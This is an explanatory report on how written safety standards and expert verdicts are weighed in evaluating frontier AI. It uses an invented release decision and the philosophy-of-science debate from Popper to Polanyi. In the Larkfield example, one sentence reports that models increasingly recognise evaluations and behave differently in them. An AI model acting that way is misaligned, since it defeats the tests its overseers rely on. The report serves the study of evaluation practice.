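# Written safety standards and expert judgement in evaluating frontier AI

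## What written standards and expert verdicts are

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to train further or to release. They rely partly on written standards, which are company policies, codes of practice, technical norms and laws written before the model existed. They also rely on expert verdicts, which are the judgements of experienced people who have examined that particular model. Regulators and outside testers use both as well.

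Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and are at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Because that level keeps rising, anyone who writes a standard for frontier AI is writing about systems that nobody has seen yet.

Evaluating such a model means testing and assessing the model, its safeguards and its developer's practices to judge risk. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the system can do, others look for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's safety procedures. Their methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score; red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and adapt as they go; and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help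 with people who have an alternative such as only the internet.

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most of these documents concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. The developer's central promise is to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. Safeguards are protective measures such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

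Capability thresholds are an unusual way to define acceptable danger compared with the standards in older industries. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare them with American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Those figures refer to harm, whereas a capability threshold refers to an ability used as a proxy for harm. How much harm follows from an ability depends on who wants to use it and what else they would need.

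### An invented release decision

The company Larkfield and its framework, model and numbers are imaginary. Larkfield's decision is a simplified version of the one real developers face.

Larkfield starts with a written threshold. Its framework commits the company to "enhanced safeguards" before it releases any model that can give meaningful help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. The threshold specifies the danger, whose abilities count (a novice's, not a virology professor's), and that the safeguards come before the release. It doesn't define how much help is meaningful or what to compare that help with. The comparison matters because a novice with a search engine already has some help. Real developers differ on which comparison to use. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous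 model and competitors' models. A model that adds little by one comparison may add a good deal by another. Larkfield's head of safety has to pick one, and picks a novice with ordinary internet access.

Next, the safety team has to choose a test. The most direct one would be to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody is going to run that experiment. The team instead uses 200 written questions about why laboratory procedures fail and how to fix them. Its test plan counts a score of 60% or more, roughly what practising biologists achieve, as an alert. The framework requires only "appropriate evaluations", so the team chooses both the questions and the threshold. It also decides whether the model may search the web, how many attempts the model gets, and whether to test a version without its trained refusals. Once the head of safety signs the plan, however, the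 alert threshold is a written standard, fixed in advance, and anyone can apply it by calculating the percentage of correct answers.

The model gets 114 questions right, or 57%. People have the least to do at this step, because the answer key and the arithmetic determine the score. It is less clear what the score shows. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions the team might have asked, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 200), about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 64%, which includes the alert line. Sampling error is easier to deal with than the test's other limitations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more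 likely to recognise an evaluation and to behave differently in it.

Larkfield has meanwhile paid two biologists with long laboratory experience to spend a week testing the model. (A week is not unusually short for the field. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.) Both biologists are uneasy afterwards. In one session, the model worked out from a vague description why a culture was dying and proposed a remedy that, in their experience, people learn only at the bench. They would call that meaningful help. Neither can say what written question would have caught it, or where the alert line should have been.

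A committee of three senior managers now has to decide what to conclude from a score below the line and the worries of two biologists. It could find that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not (a rule-out), or that the committee cannot rule the threshold out. Developers do use the third finding in practice. In 2025 several announced either early-warning alerts or an inability to rule a threshold out, and then, as Bengio and colleagues describe, applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Under the test plan, a score of 57% is not an alert, but nothing in Larkfield's framework specifies whether the absence of an alert amounts to a rule-out. After an afternoon of argument, the committee finds that it cannot rule the threshold out and decides to proceed as if the model had reached it.

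An annex to the framework lists the enhanced safeguards that must all be in place: filters for dangerous biology, monitoring of user accounts, and tighter security around the weights. It requires the filters to be "robust" but sets no numerical threshold. A red team attacks them and gets through four times, engineers patch the holes, and the red team tries again. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR the same cycle of tests and fixes before real release decisions. Someone has to decide when to stop. Developers often set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Larkfield's chief executive reads and signs one, and the company releases the model without needing anyone outside to agree. Larkfield is invented, but in February 2026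 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a real developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Rules, principles and the people who read them

Larkfield's papers contain two kinds of norm, rules and principles. "A score of 60% or more counts as an alert" is a rule, because its writers specified the conditions in advance and applying it takes little judgement. The requirement that filters be "robust" is a principle, because it is stated in general terms and whoever applies it must decide what it means. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a driving example, in which a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

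They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum, and their examples for frontier AI show why. Their example of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and their example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The rule is far more specific, and a regulator could check whether a developer had followed it. But a developer following it would still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, which tests to run and how much effort to put into them, so on the question of how to test, the rule is close to a principle.

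Lawyers contrast rules with standards, and by "standard" they mean what this report calls a principle. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content only afterwards. People who work on AI safety use "standard" much more loosely, for almost any codified text against which they judge a model or a company. This report uses "written standard" in that loose sense, so a written standard can consist of rules, of principles or, like Larkfield's framework, of both. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the amount of detail in a law from when that detail is supplied, so a rule with fifty conditions is still a rule if all fifty were set before people acted.

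An expert verdict is an experienced practitioner's judgement on a particular case, whether or not the practitioner can state a general reason for it. The two biologists gave an expert verdict when they judged this model from years of laboratory experience, with no general rule to offer. Many other human decisions at Larkfield were not expert verdicts. The safety team was drafting a rule when it chose 60%, and the chief executive was exercising authority when he signed the safety case, authority he would have had even if he knew no biology.

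The remaining role is that of the interpreter, the person or body whose task is to say what a written standard requires in a given case, as judges do. At Larkfield, the committee interpreted its own company's standard to judge its own company's product. Under the principle-based regulation that Schuett and colleagues describe, companies also interpret the principles first and decide how to comply, and the regulator then checks whether their behaviour is consistent with the principles. The interpreter and the expert need not be the same person. Larkfield's biologists knew more about dying cultures than anyone else in the building, but they had no power to decide what "meaningful" required of the company.

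### Writing, applying and departing from a standard

"Judgement" can mean several different acts here, and an argument for or against it may hold for one and fail for another.

One kind of judgement goes into writing a standard. Somebody chose 60% rather than 50%, and chose questions about laboratory procedure rather than, for example, questions about acquiring materials. Even the strictest rule depends on such choices. According to Schuett and colleagues, policymakers determine the content of a rule when they draft it, while the content of a principle is determined later, when the regulated company interprets it and acts. Replacing a principle with a rule therefore means the judgement is made earlier, and usually by different people. Writers can also postpone the judgement. One company policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), left the thresholds for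 some worrying capabilities unwritten and promised ongoing assessments instead.

The committee needed judgement to apply the word "meaningful" in its standard, and the engineers needed it to apply "robust". Using judgement in this way is part of following the text, which cannot be followed without it. Even the 60% rule requires a little judgement when a marker has to decide whether a half-right answer counts as correct.

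A decision departs from a standard when the text is clear and covers the case, but someone decides otherwise. The committee at Larkfield did not do this, but only because the framework had a gap in it. Suppose the framework had also said that a model scoring below 60% has not reached the threshold and that the company will release it with ordinary safeguards. A committee that still imposed the enhanced safeguards, on the word of two biologists, would have overridden its own rule. So would a committee that had a score of 61% and a written duty to add safeguards, but released the model without them because it thought the model harmless. Most people will like the first departure better than the second, but both set aside a clear text in favour of somebody's view of the case.

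It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. If the framework allows the committee to add safeguards wherever expert concern remains, adding them applies the text rather than departing from it. Larkfield also has two layers of text, a framework that states the threshold in words and a test plan with a 60% line that the team wrote to serve that threshold. A committee that disregards the score because the biologists saw meaningful help departs from the test plan but arguably follows the framework. A team that sees a score of 61% and then decides the line should have been 65% will describe this as writing the standard, but it has departed from the rule and changed the text afterwards.

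### Three questions

Had the framework closed its gap, Larkfield's managers would have had to face some questions that they were able to avoid.

To reproduce the biologists' verdict with written rules, the company would have needed a better test or a longer list of conditions. Someone with no feel for laboratory work would have to be able to apply the rules and reach the same verdict as the biologists, for this model and for the next one. The rules would have to match only the biologists' verdicts, not their reasoning, which the biologists themselves may be unable to explain.

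The second question is which should prevail when a written standard and an expert verdict conflict. It matters even if the first question has an encouraging answer, because rules that match the experts in nine cases out of ten still conflict with them in the tenth. The disagreement alone does not show who is wrong. The biologists may have seen something that the test missed, or one vivid session may have impressed them more than it should have.

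The last question is who should say what the rules mean. The candidates include the developer, a regulator, a court and an outside evaluator, and they differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and whether anyone can overrule them. Even if a company always put its written rules above its experts, someone would still have to decide what counts as "meaningful" help.

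## Rules of scientific method tested against the verdicts of scientists

Physicists can usually tell good work in their field from bad. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science tried to write a rule that would reach the same verdicts as the physicists, whoever applied it. Larkfield would have to do the same for its biologists. The philosophers' attempt is a useful precedent because the verdicts are famous and one of the philosophers spelled out what it would take for a rule to fail.

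Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), professor of logic at the London School of Economics, described a way to test rules of scientific method against the verdicts of scientists in his paper "History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions", reprinted in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1978). He used the legal term "statute law" for general written rules of scientific method and "case law" for the verdicts that scientists have accumulated on particular theories and experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he counted it in favour of a theory of rationality if the theory could show the history of science to be fairly rational, and against the theory if it could not.

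### Popper's rule and how to criticise it

Lakatos began with a rule proposed by the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper recalled that in the summer of 1919 he grew dissatisfied with the Marxist theory of history, psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's individual psychology, and asked why they were so different from Newton's theory and relativity. He had therefore reached his verdicts before he had a rule, and he needed a rule that would produce them.

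His rule is known as the demarcation criterion because it is meant to separate science from everything else. A theory belongs to science only if observation could refute it, and its defenders must say beforehand which observations would make them give it up. Lakatos describes the procedure as a game with fixed moves. A scientist proposes a consistent hypothesis and names an observation that would contradict it. Colleagues must agree that current techniques can establish whether the observation occurs, and then they run the experiment repeatedly. The hypothesis survives to face further challenges unless the observation occurs, in which case scientists reject it and look for a replacement, which must account for whatever the old one got right and predict something more. Larkfield's 60% line works in much the same way, because its writers decided what would count as an alert before anyone knew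 the score.

Popper used his rule against the psychoanalysts. He asked what a patient could do that would refute psychoanalysis itself, rather than one analyst's diagnosis, and he received no answer.

Popper called his rules of scientific method conventions, like the rules of chess, so it is hard to see at first how anyone could show one to be wrong. One can ask whether a convention suits a purpose, but Popper thought the choice of purpose was beyond rational argument. Lakatos found this unsatisfactory. Popper had demanded that every scientist name the conditions for giving up a theory but had never named any for giving up his own criterion, so Lakatos proposed some.

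### The strict test, premise by premise

The proposal copies the form of Popper's own rule. Popper would reject a theory if it contradicted an observation that scientists accept. Lakatos would reject a rule of method if it contradicted a verdict that leading scientists accept. Turned on Popper's criterion, the argument has five premises:

1. Over the last two centuries, leading scientists have largely agreed on whether particular achievements were scientific or crankish, although they have never agreed on a general criterion.
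2. A general rule must class the work they acknowledge as the best as scientific, and philosophers should reject any rule that does not.
3. Popper's rule requires scientists to state in advance which observations would make them give up even their most basic assumptions.
4. Newtonians could not have named such an observation for Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation.
5. Leading scientists, and Popper himself, regard Newtonian science as one of the great achievements.

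It follows that Popper's rule condemns the Newtonians along with the psychoanalysts, and that philosophers should reject it.

Lakatos argues that science would fall into ruins if scientists did not agree in their verdicts, much as Popper had argued that it would without agreement on observations, but he offers no survey to show that they do agree. The claim that they agree is most secure for celebrated cases, whose outcomes are already known. It is less secure for work in progress, which is what an evaluator of an unreleased AI model has to judge. Requiring rules to fit scientists' verdicts does not assume that scientists are always right. Lakatos accepts the verdicts only to criticise general definitions, and he concedes that deciding who belongs to the "scientific élite" is not simply an empirical matter.

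The claim about the Newtonians needs the most support, and Lakatos defends it with an invented story. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet. When the planet strays from that path, he keeps Newton's laws and supposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first. He calculates where the second planet must be and waits three years for a telescope large enough to show it. The telescope shows nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and asks for money to send up a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Newtonians would have celebrated any successful search as a triumph. Since every search fails, either somebody proposes another hypothesis or the episode is forgotten in old periodicals.

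The logic behind the story is simple. Let N stand for Newton's laws, I for the planet's starting position and speed, and C for the assumption that nothing else is affecting its motion. Together they imply a path P:

(N and I and C) → P.

If astronomers observe that P is false, at least one of N, I and C must be false, but logic alone does not determine which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this general point in 1906, some thirty years before Popper's work. The philosopher Worrall explains that any test of Newton's theory against planetary positions also relies on further "auxiliary assumptions". A Newtonian can always blame these assumptions when a prediction fails.

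Popper could apply his rule to whole packages instead of individual theories, requiring only that observation be able to refute a theory together with its starting conditions and its assumptions about instruments. Lakatos thought this a considerable retreat, because an ingenious scientist could then save a favourite theory by altering an obscure part of the package. He also thought it would not help, because large research projects always have known anomalies (observations that don't fit), and the best scientists routinely put them aside and carry on.

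Popper answered Lakatos in 1974, in *Replies to My Critics*, and restated his position in 1983. As Rubin (2025) summarises it in *The Replication Crisis in Lakatos' Philosophy of Science*, a theory is scientific only if it is *logically* falsifiable, meaning that it can be refuted by deduction. On this reading, Newton's laws are falsifiable if some conceivable observation, such as a planet travelling in a square, would contradict them, regardless of what Newtonians would have promised if asked.

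This is a fair answer to the third premise, which is about the conduct of scientists rather than the logic of theories. But the premise does have a basis in Popper, who wrote in his criticism of psychoanalysis that scientists must lay down criteria of refutation beforehand. The story of the straying planet is also a problem for the logical version, because even a square orbit contradicts Newton's laws only if no other force is acting. In a companion paper, Lakatos admitted that he was at a loss to understand Popper, and wondered whether Popper's problem was different from the one he had reconstructed.

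### What physicists and astronomers actually did

Mercury's orbit gave physicists a real case like that of the fictional straying planet. The orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round the sun. Newtonians could attribute most of this movement to the pull of the other planets, but a remainder of about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, did not fit their theory. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter, dates the discovery to 1859 and uses it to show how much anomaly scientific communities tolerate, in contrast to Popper's picture of immediate rejection. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the remainder in 1915. Lakatos reports that in the half-century between, most physicists shelved the problem or proposed makeshift solutions. Hardly anyone now thinks they should have stopped using Newton's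 theory, although Popper's rule required it.

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom breaks another of Popper's rules, the one against inconsistency. Ernest Rutherford had pictured electrons circling a nucleus like planets. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, a circling electron gives off radiation, loses energy and falls into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that this didn't happen. He allowed the electron only those orbits in which its angular momentum was a whole multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant, and supposed that it radiated only when it jumped from one orbit to another, at a frequency ν fixed by E = hν, where E is the energy released. The electron obeyed ordinary mechanics in its orbits but not during its jumps, so Bohr's theory relied on an older one that it contradicted. Popper held that scientists must reject a self-contradictory system because every statement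 follows from a contradiction, which leaves the system with no information to convey.

Physicists got a great deal out of Bohr's system all the same. It implied that the wavelengths λ of the light from hydrogen obey

1/λ = R(1/m² − 1/n²),

where R is a constant and m and n are whole numbers, with n larger than m. Physicists already knew the lines for m = 2 and m = 3, the Balmer and Paschen series. Lakatos credits Lyman, Brackett and Pfund with finding the series for m = 1, 4 and 5 in 1914, 1922 and 1924. Had scientists kept to Popper's rule book, he argues, Bohr's paper would never have appeared in print. He makes the same complaint about mathematics, where the early infinitesimal calculus and naive set theory both flourished for a time in spite of known paradoxes.

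Inductivism ran into trouble too, as Popper's rule had. Inductivists hold that scientists should start from established facts and accept only generalisations that they can properly draw from them. For a long time their leading example was Newton's law of gravitation, supposedly drawn from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Duhem showed that it could not have been. Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an exact ellipse around the sun. Under Newton's law, the planets also pull on one another, so none of them moves in an exact ellipse. Newton's law therefore contradicts the statements it was supposedly drawn from, which a valid generalisation cannot do. Duhem found a similar problem in Ampère's theory of electromagnetism. Lakatos concludes that if science is rational because it is inductive, then actual science has not been rational.

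Conventionalists judge theories by their simplicity. They see a theory as a set of pigeonholes for the facts, and think scientists should exchange a cumbersome set for a simpler one. Their favourite example was Copernicus, who put the sun instead of the earth in the middle of the planetary system. The philosopher Michael Polanyi still wrote of the "striking beauty" of Copernicus's simpler picture. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn went back to the primary sources in a 1957 book, and Lakatos thinks his study settled the matter. Copernicus had kept the ancient astronomers' circles upon circles, and his full system was at least as complex as Ptolemy's, which it replaced. Astronomers may have had good reasons for accepting his system, but they could not have chosen it for being simpler.

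### Why Lakatos withdrew the test

By this point Lakatos had his own rule system to defend, which appraised research programmes rather than single theories. A programme is a series of theories with a shared "hard core" of assumptions, which its members agree not to give up, and a shared plan for developing the rest. It is progressive as long as its members keep predicting new facts with some success. It is degenerating if they only explain facts after the event, or take over facts that a rival programme predicted. On this account, the Newtonians were right to set aside the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Bohr was right to build on inconsistent foundations, because both programmes were producing new facts.

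Feyerabend and Kuhn promptly tried to refute this system with verdicts that it got wrong, and Lakatos came to accept that they could. Under his rules, no single experiment should overturn a well-established theory, yet physicists gave up the parity principle, which holds that nature does not distinguish left from right, almost as soon as experiments went against it in 1957. His rules also give little credit to patient trial and error that follows no grand programme, though scientists respect some of it, such as the work on spectra between 1870 and 1900. He concluded that the strict test would refute any rule system, which makes it useless for choosing between rules. His reason was that no set of human judgements is completely rational, and no rational rule could match all of them. In the companion paper he says that he does not hold to the strict test and used it only as a step in the argument.

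He replaced it in two stages. If a rule clashes with a verdict, the scientific community should first have time to think about it, because scientists may decide to give up the verdict rather than the rule. Philosophers should also compare rule systems instead of rejecting them one at a time. The better system recovers more of the verdicts scientists have already given. It should also predict verdicts that its predecessors gave no reason to expect, or lead scientists to revise earlier verdicts.

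Lakatos thought a rule of scientific method could be right where an older verdict was wrong, and he gave two examples. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy and momentum are conserved only on average over many atomic events. Experiments by Compton and Simon and by Bothe and Geiger contradicted the theory almost at once. The mathematician and historian Bartel van der Waerden thought the theory bad and, according to Lakatos, took trouble to clear Slater of responsibility for it. By Popper's rule, the theory was good science because it was bold and experiments could, and did, refute it. The same reasoning restored the phlogiston theory of burning to the history of science, after earlier historians had classed it with superstition.

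The table shows how the comparison works, using ten invented cases, invented scientists and two invented rule systems. System A, the stricter one, counts work as sound unless its author has kept a theory after a failed test. System B counts work as sound if the theory is still predicting new facts. The last column gives the scientists' verdicts after they have had some years to reconsider.

| Invented case | Kept after a failed test? | Predicting new facts? | Scientists' first verdict | System A | System B | Verdict on reflection |
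|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 2 | No | Yes | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
| 6 | Yes | No | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| 7 | Yes | No | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Unsound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
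| 9 | Yes | Yes | Unsound | Unsound | Sound | Sound |
| 10 | No | No | Sound | Sound | Unsound | Sound |

Both systems fail the strict test, under which a single clash is enough for rejection. Each matches the scientists' first verdicts in seven of the ten cases. The scientists later come round to System B on cases 8 and 9, which raises its matches to nine and lowers System A's to five. They never come round to System A on cases 3, 4 and 5. System B's one remaining miss is case 10, which resembles the patient work on spectra.

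The result depends heavily on the last column. The agreement counts in favour of System B if the scientists changed their minds about cases 8 and 9 because of new evidence, but if they did so because they had all been taught System B as students, it shows only that the teaching worked. Lakatos's requirement that a system anticipate further verdicts helps somewhat, because it is easy to write a rule that fits ten known cases and harder to write one that also predicts the eleventh. But an eleventh verdict from people trained on the rule would not be independent either.

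Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, saw circular reasoning in this comparison and suggested fixing the verdicts first. According to the website Rational Realm, he proposed listing standard cases that scientists today approve, such as the superiority of Newton's mechanics over Aristotle's by 1800, and preferring whichever system of rules makes the largest number of them rational. This stops a philosopher from choosing cases to suit the rule, but it also prevents a rule from correcting any verdict on the list, which was half of what Lakatos wanted from the comparison.

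### Feyerabend's objection about time limits

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and most persistent critic, raised a different objection, which was that Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a programme that has stopped predicting anything new. Such a programme may be finished, or it may be at the start of a slow stretch before a much longer advance. Unless the rules specify how long scientists should wait, they never require anyone to stop. In a paper finished in 1969 and published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were no more than "verbal ornaments". Kuhn similarly demanded criteria that scientists could use at the time, and not only in retrospect.

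Lakatos replied that both critics had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as a gambler may rationally make a risky bet. But the scientist may not deny the programme's poor record, which must always be public. Lakatos thought the rules still had practical consequences, because journal editors should refuse papers from a degenerating programme and foundations should refuse to fund it.

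This is only a partial answer, because the missing time limit matters again as soon as anyone acts on the appraisal. An editor, for example, may have to decide this month whether the programme behind a paper is degenerating. Lakatos saw that such decisions would be open to dispute. In a footnote he accepts that they need common sense, by which he means judging particular cases by general principles but not mechanically, and he claims that Duhem's and Popper's systems need it too. He adds that it should be possible to appeal a decision, with people stating and criticising the common sense behind it. In the terms used for Larkfield's framework, his "statute law" contains principles as well as rules, and much of its application depends on the principles.

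Lakatos's own account of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, shows what can go wrong. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons emitted in beta decay have a continuous range of energies. Physicists expected each decay to release a fixed amount, so some energy seemed to vanish. Bohr was prepared to give up conservation of energy in single nuclear events. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy. In 1933 Lise Meitner conceded that every attempt to save the conservation law needed a second process in the decay, and that nobody had found one. In Lakatos's terms, the programme for saving the law was degenerating. He reports that most leading physicists in these years believed the conservation laws broke down in the nucleus.

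They were mistaken. Enrico Fermi built a theory of beta decay on Pauli's particle, the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956. The programmes based on conservation advanced while their rivals produced nothing. A foundation following Lakatos's advice in 1933 could reasonably have refused to fund the side that turned out to be right. Asking the leading physicists instead would not have helped, because most of them would have given the same advice. Lakatos acknowledged this problem, writing that one can be wise only after the event.

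### The Laudan project

Lakatos, Kuhn, Feyerabend and Laudan all claimed that their accounts of science rested on its history. By the mid-1980s, Laudan and several colleagues had come to doubt this. According to the philosopher Stephen Perry's seminar notes (Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*), they thought that philosophers had used historical cases as illustrations and that nobody had systematically tested the rival models against the historical record, so they set out to test them.

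The first step was to break whole philosophies of science into separate claims that a historian could check. In *Scientific Change* (1986), Laudan, Donovan and colleagues restated the main authors' views in neutral language, so that Kuhn's paradigms, Lakatos's research programmes and Laudan's research traditions all became "guiding assumptions". Their list has more than twenty headings, most with several theses under them, each credited to the authors who held it. Many of the theses contradict each other. Popper and Lakatos say that a new set of guiding assumptions always accommodates the explanatory successes of the old one, while Kuhn, Feyerabend and Laudan say that it seldom does. Kuhn thinks competition between sets of guiding assumptions is the exception, while the others think it is the rule. Two theses are close to the centre of Lakatos's system: that scientists judge guiding assumptions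 largely by their success in making novel predictions, and that they ignore difficulties as long as that success continues.

Historians and philosophers then tested subsets of the theses against particular episodes. The results appeared in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988), edited by Donovan, Laudan and Laudan. Its case studies begin with Galileo's support for Copernicus, Newton's rejection of a mechanical aether, and the vortex theory of motion between 1687 and 1713, and go on to chemistry from the eighteenth century to the twentieth. The 1992 edition had nineteen contributors, according to the publisher. The editors saw no prospect of general laws emerging from historians' work alone, so they treated the model as scientists treat a hypothesis, deriving claims from it and looking for cases that contradicted them.

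The editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions do exist in the physical sciences and do matter. But the supposed importance of novel predictions and the alleged insignificance of anomalies seemed to them to be without foundation. Both results count against Lakatos, who had invited historical research to confirm his account, and they come from the largest organised attempt to check it. He had made novel prediction the mark of a progressive programme, and his defence of the scientists who set aside the anomaly in Mercury's orbit depended on their being free to ignore anomalies as long as the programme was progressing.

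James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, liked the project's basic idea, but in *The justification and selection of scientific theories* (1989) he doubted that it made sense to test many separate theses taken from the writings of a few philosophers. The failure of a single thesis may show little about the model it came from, particularly if the model's author meant it to hold only in combination with others. Perry notes that the case studies all came from the physical sciences and that each had only one author. The second limitation seems more serious, because whether scientists ignored an anomaly or merely postponed it is a matter of interpretation. With one historian for each episode, the project could not measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often a second historian reading the same sources would have reached the same result.

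The project's organisers also changed the question. They wanted to know how science actually works and deliberately removed recommendations from the theses, whereas Lakatos was comparing rules with scientists' verdicts on what was good work. A finding that scientists gave little attention to novel predictions shows that his rule describes their behaviour badly, but it doesn't by itself show that giving them more attention would have been wrong. Lakatos had always allowed that a good rule might correct the practice.

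### Conclusions from the failures

None of the four rule systems, including Lakatos's own, matches every verdict of leading scientists. The philosophers who accepted this drew very different lessons from it.

Feyerabend concluded that there is no general theory of scientific rationality and no such thing as scientific rationality. The second conclusion also depends on the assumption that a decision can be rational only if it follows from a general rule, and the historical cases do not support that assumption. Bohr had good reasons for ignoring the conflict in his theory of the atom, whether or not any philosopher has a rule that covers them.

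Lakatos concluded that philosophers should look for a better rule system and judge it by comparison with others. Of the possible conclusions, this one requires the least evidence. It depends only on some systems doing better than others, and Popper's account did match verdicts of scientists that the inductivists' account had failed to match. However, a rule system always remains provisional. Even the best one available will conflict with some verdicts, and a scientist facing such a conflict can't tell from the system's past record whether to revise the rule or the verdict. Lakatos accepted this and let neither the rules nor the scientists' verdicts prevail in every case.

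Polanyi held that scientists judge particular cases rationally but that no general theory will capture how they do it. The failure of known rules makes this plausible but does not prove it, since a rule nobody has thought of yet might succeed. Polanyi instead based his view on an account of tacit knowledge, which skilled people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

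## Whether expert judgement can be put into words

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought that knowing a field's written rules did not make anyone good at it. Several other philosophers reached similar conclusions. Kuhn started from the criteria that scientists share, Kant and Wittgenstein from what it takes to apply any rule, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart from the general words used in laws. Lakatos distrusted such conclusions and, as Forrai explains in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, gave the name "elitism" to the view that good science differs from bad but that nobody can write the difference down as explicit rules.

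### Polanyi's cyclists and doctors

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi began from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example is a cyclist, who can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may be mistaken about how it works. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) adds examples from hospitals and laboratories. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. How we recognise a face is also hard to put into words. The British police of the time kept 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others.

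Polanyi explains these cases by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something, and his argument has three premises:

1. A skilled person attends to a whole, such as a patient's illness, by relying on many details.
2. Nobody can rely on a detail in this way and attend to it for its own sake at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.
3. People can reliably report only what they attend to.

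It follows that an expert at work can't give a full account of what the verdict rests on.

That conclusion is about the moment of performance. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi's "cannot tell" means that people cannot tell at any one time or that they can never tell, and most of Polanyi's evidence supports only the first, weaker reading. He describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones. Their knowledge was tacit, but the experimenters had chosen the syllables and could have listed them, and anyone with that list could have predicted the shocks at least as well as the subjects did.

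Polanyi accepted that researchers may find out how cyclists balance, and he proposed a formula himself. A rider leaning at an angle α and travelling at speed v should steer into the lean along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. For small angles, elementary mechanics gives r ≈ v²/(gα), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²) and α is in radians. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s and leaning by 5 degrees (0.087 radians) therefore needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Cyclists don't calculate this as they ride, although a robot might.

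Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, argues that Polanyi's account of how cyclists balance is completely mistaken. He cites a 1988 study by Doyle, who examined the marks that wet tyres left on dry ground and found that riders entering a turn quickly first steer away from it for a moment. This evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows how a rider starts a turn, while Polanyi's formula describes how to recover from a lean that has already begun.

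Gourlay's other, more serious objection is that experts may have no hidden rules for interviewers to extract. Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), that skilled performers observe rules without knowing them as rules. But many researchers who study movement explain coordination by the physical properties of a body in its surroundings, without supposing that the person has stored any rule. On their account, people break from a walk into a run automatically because of how their nerves, muscles and bones work together. Even if these researchers are right, interviewers could still watch what an expert does and write a rule that fits it.

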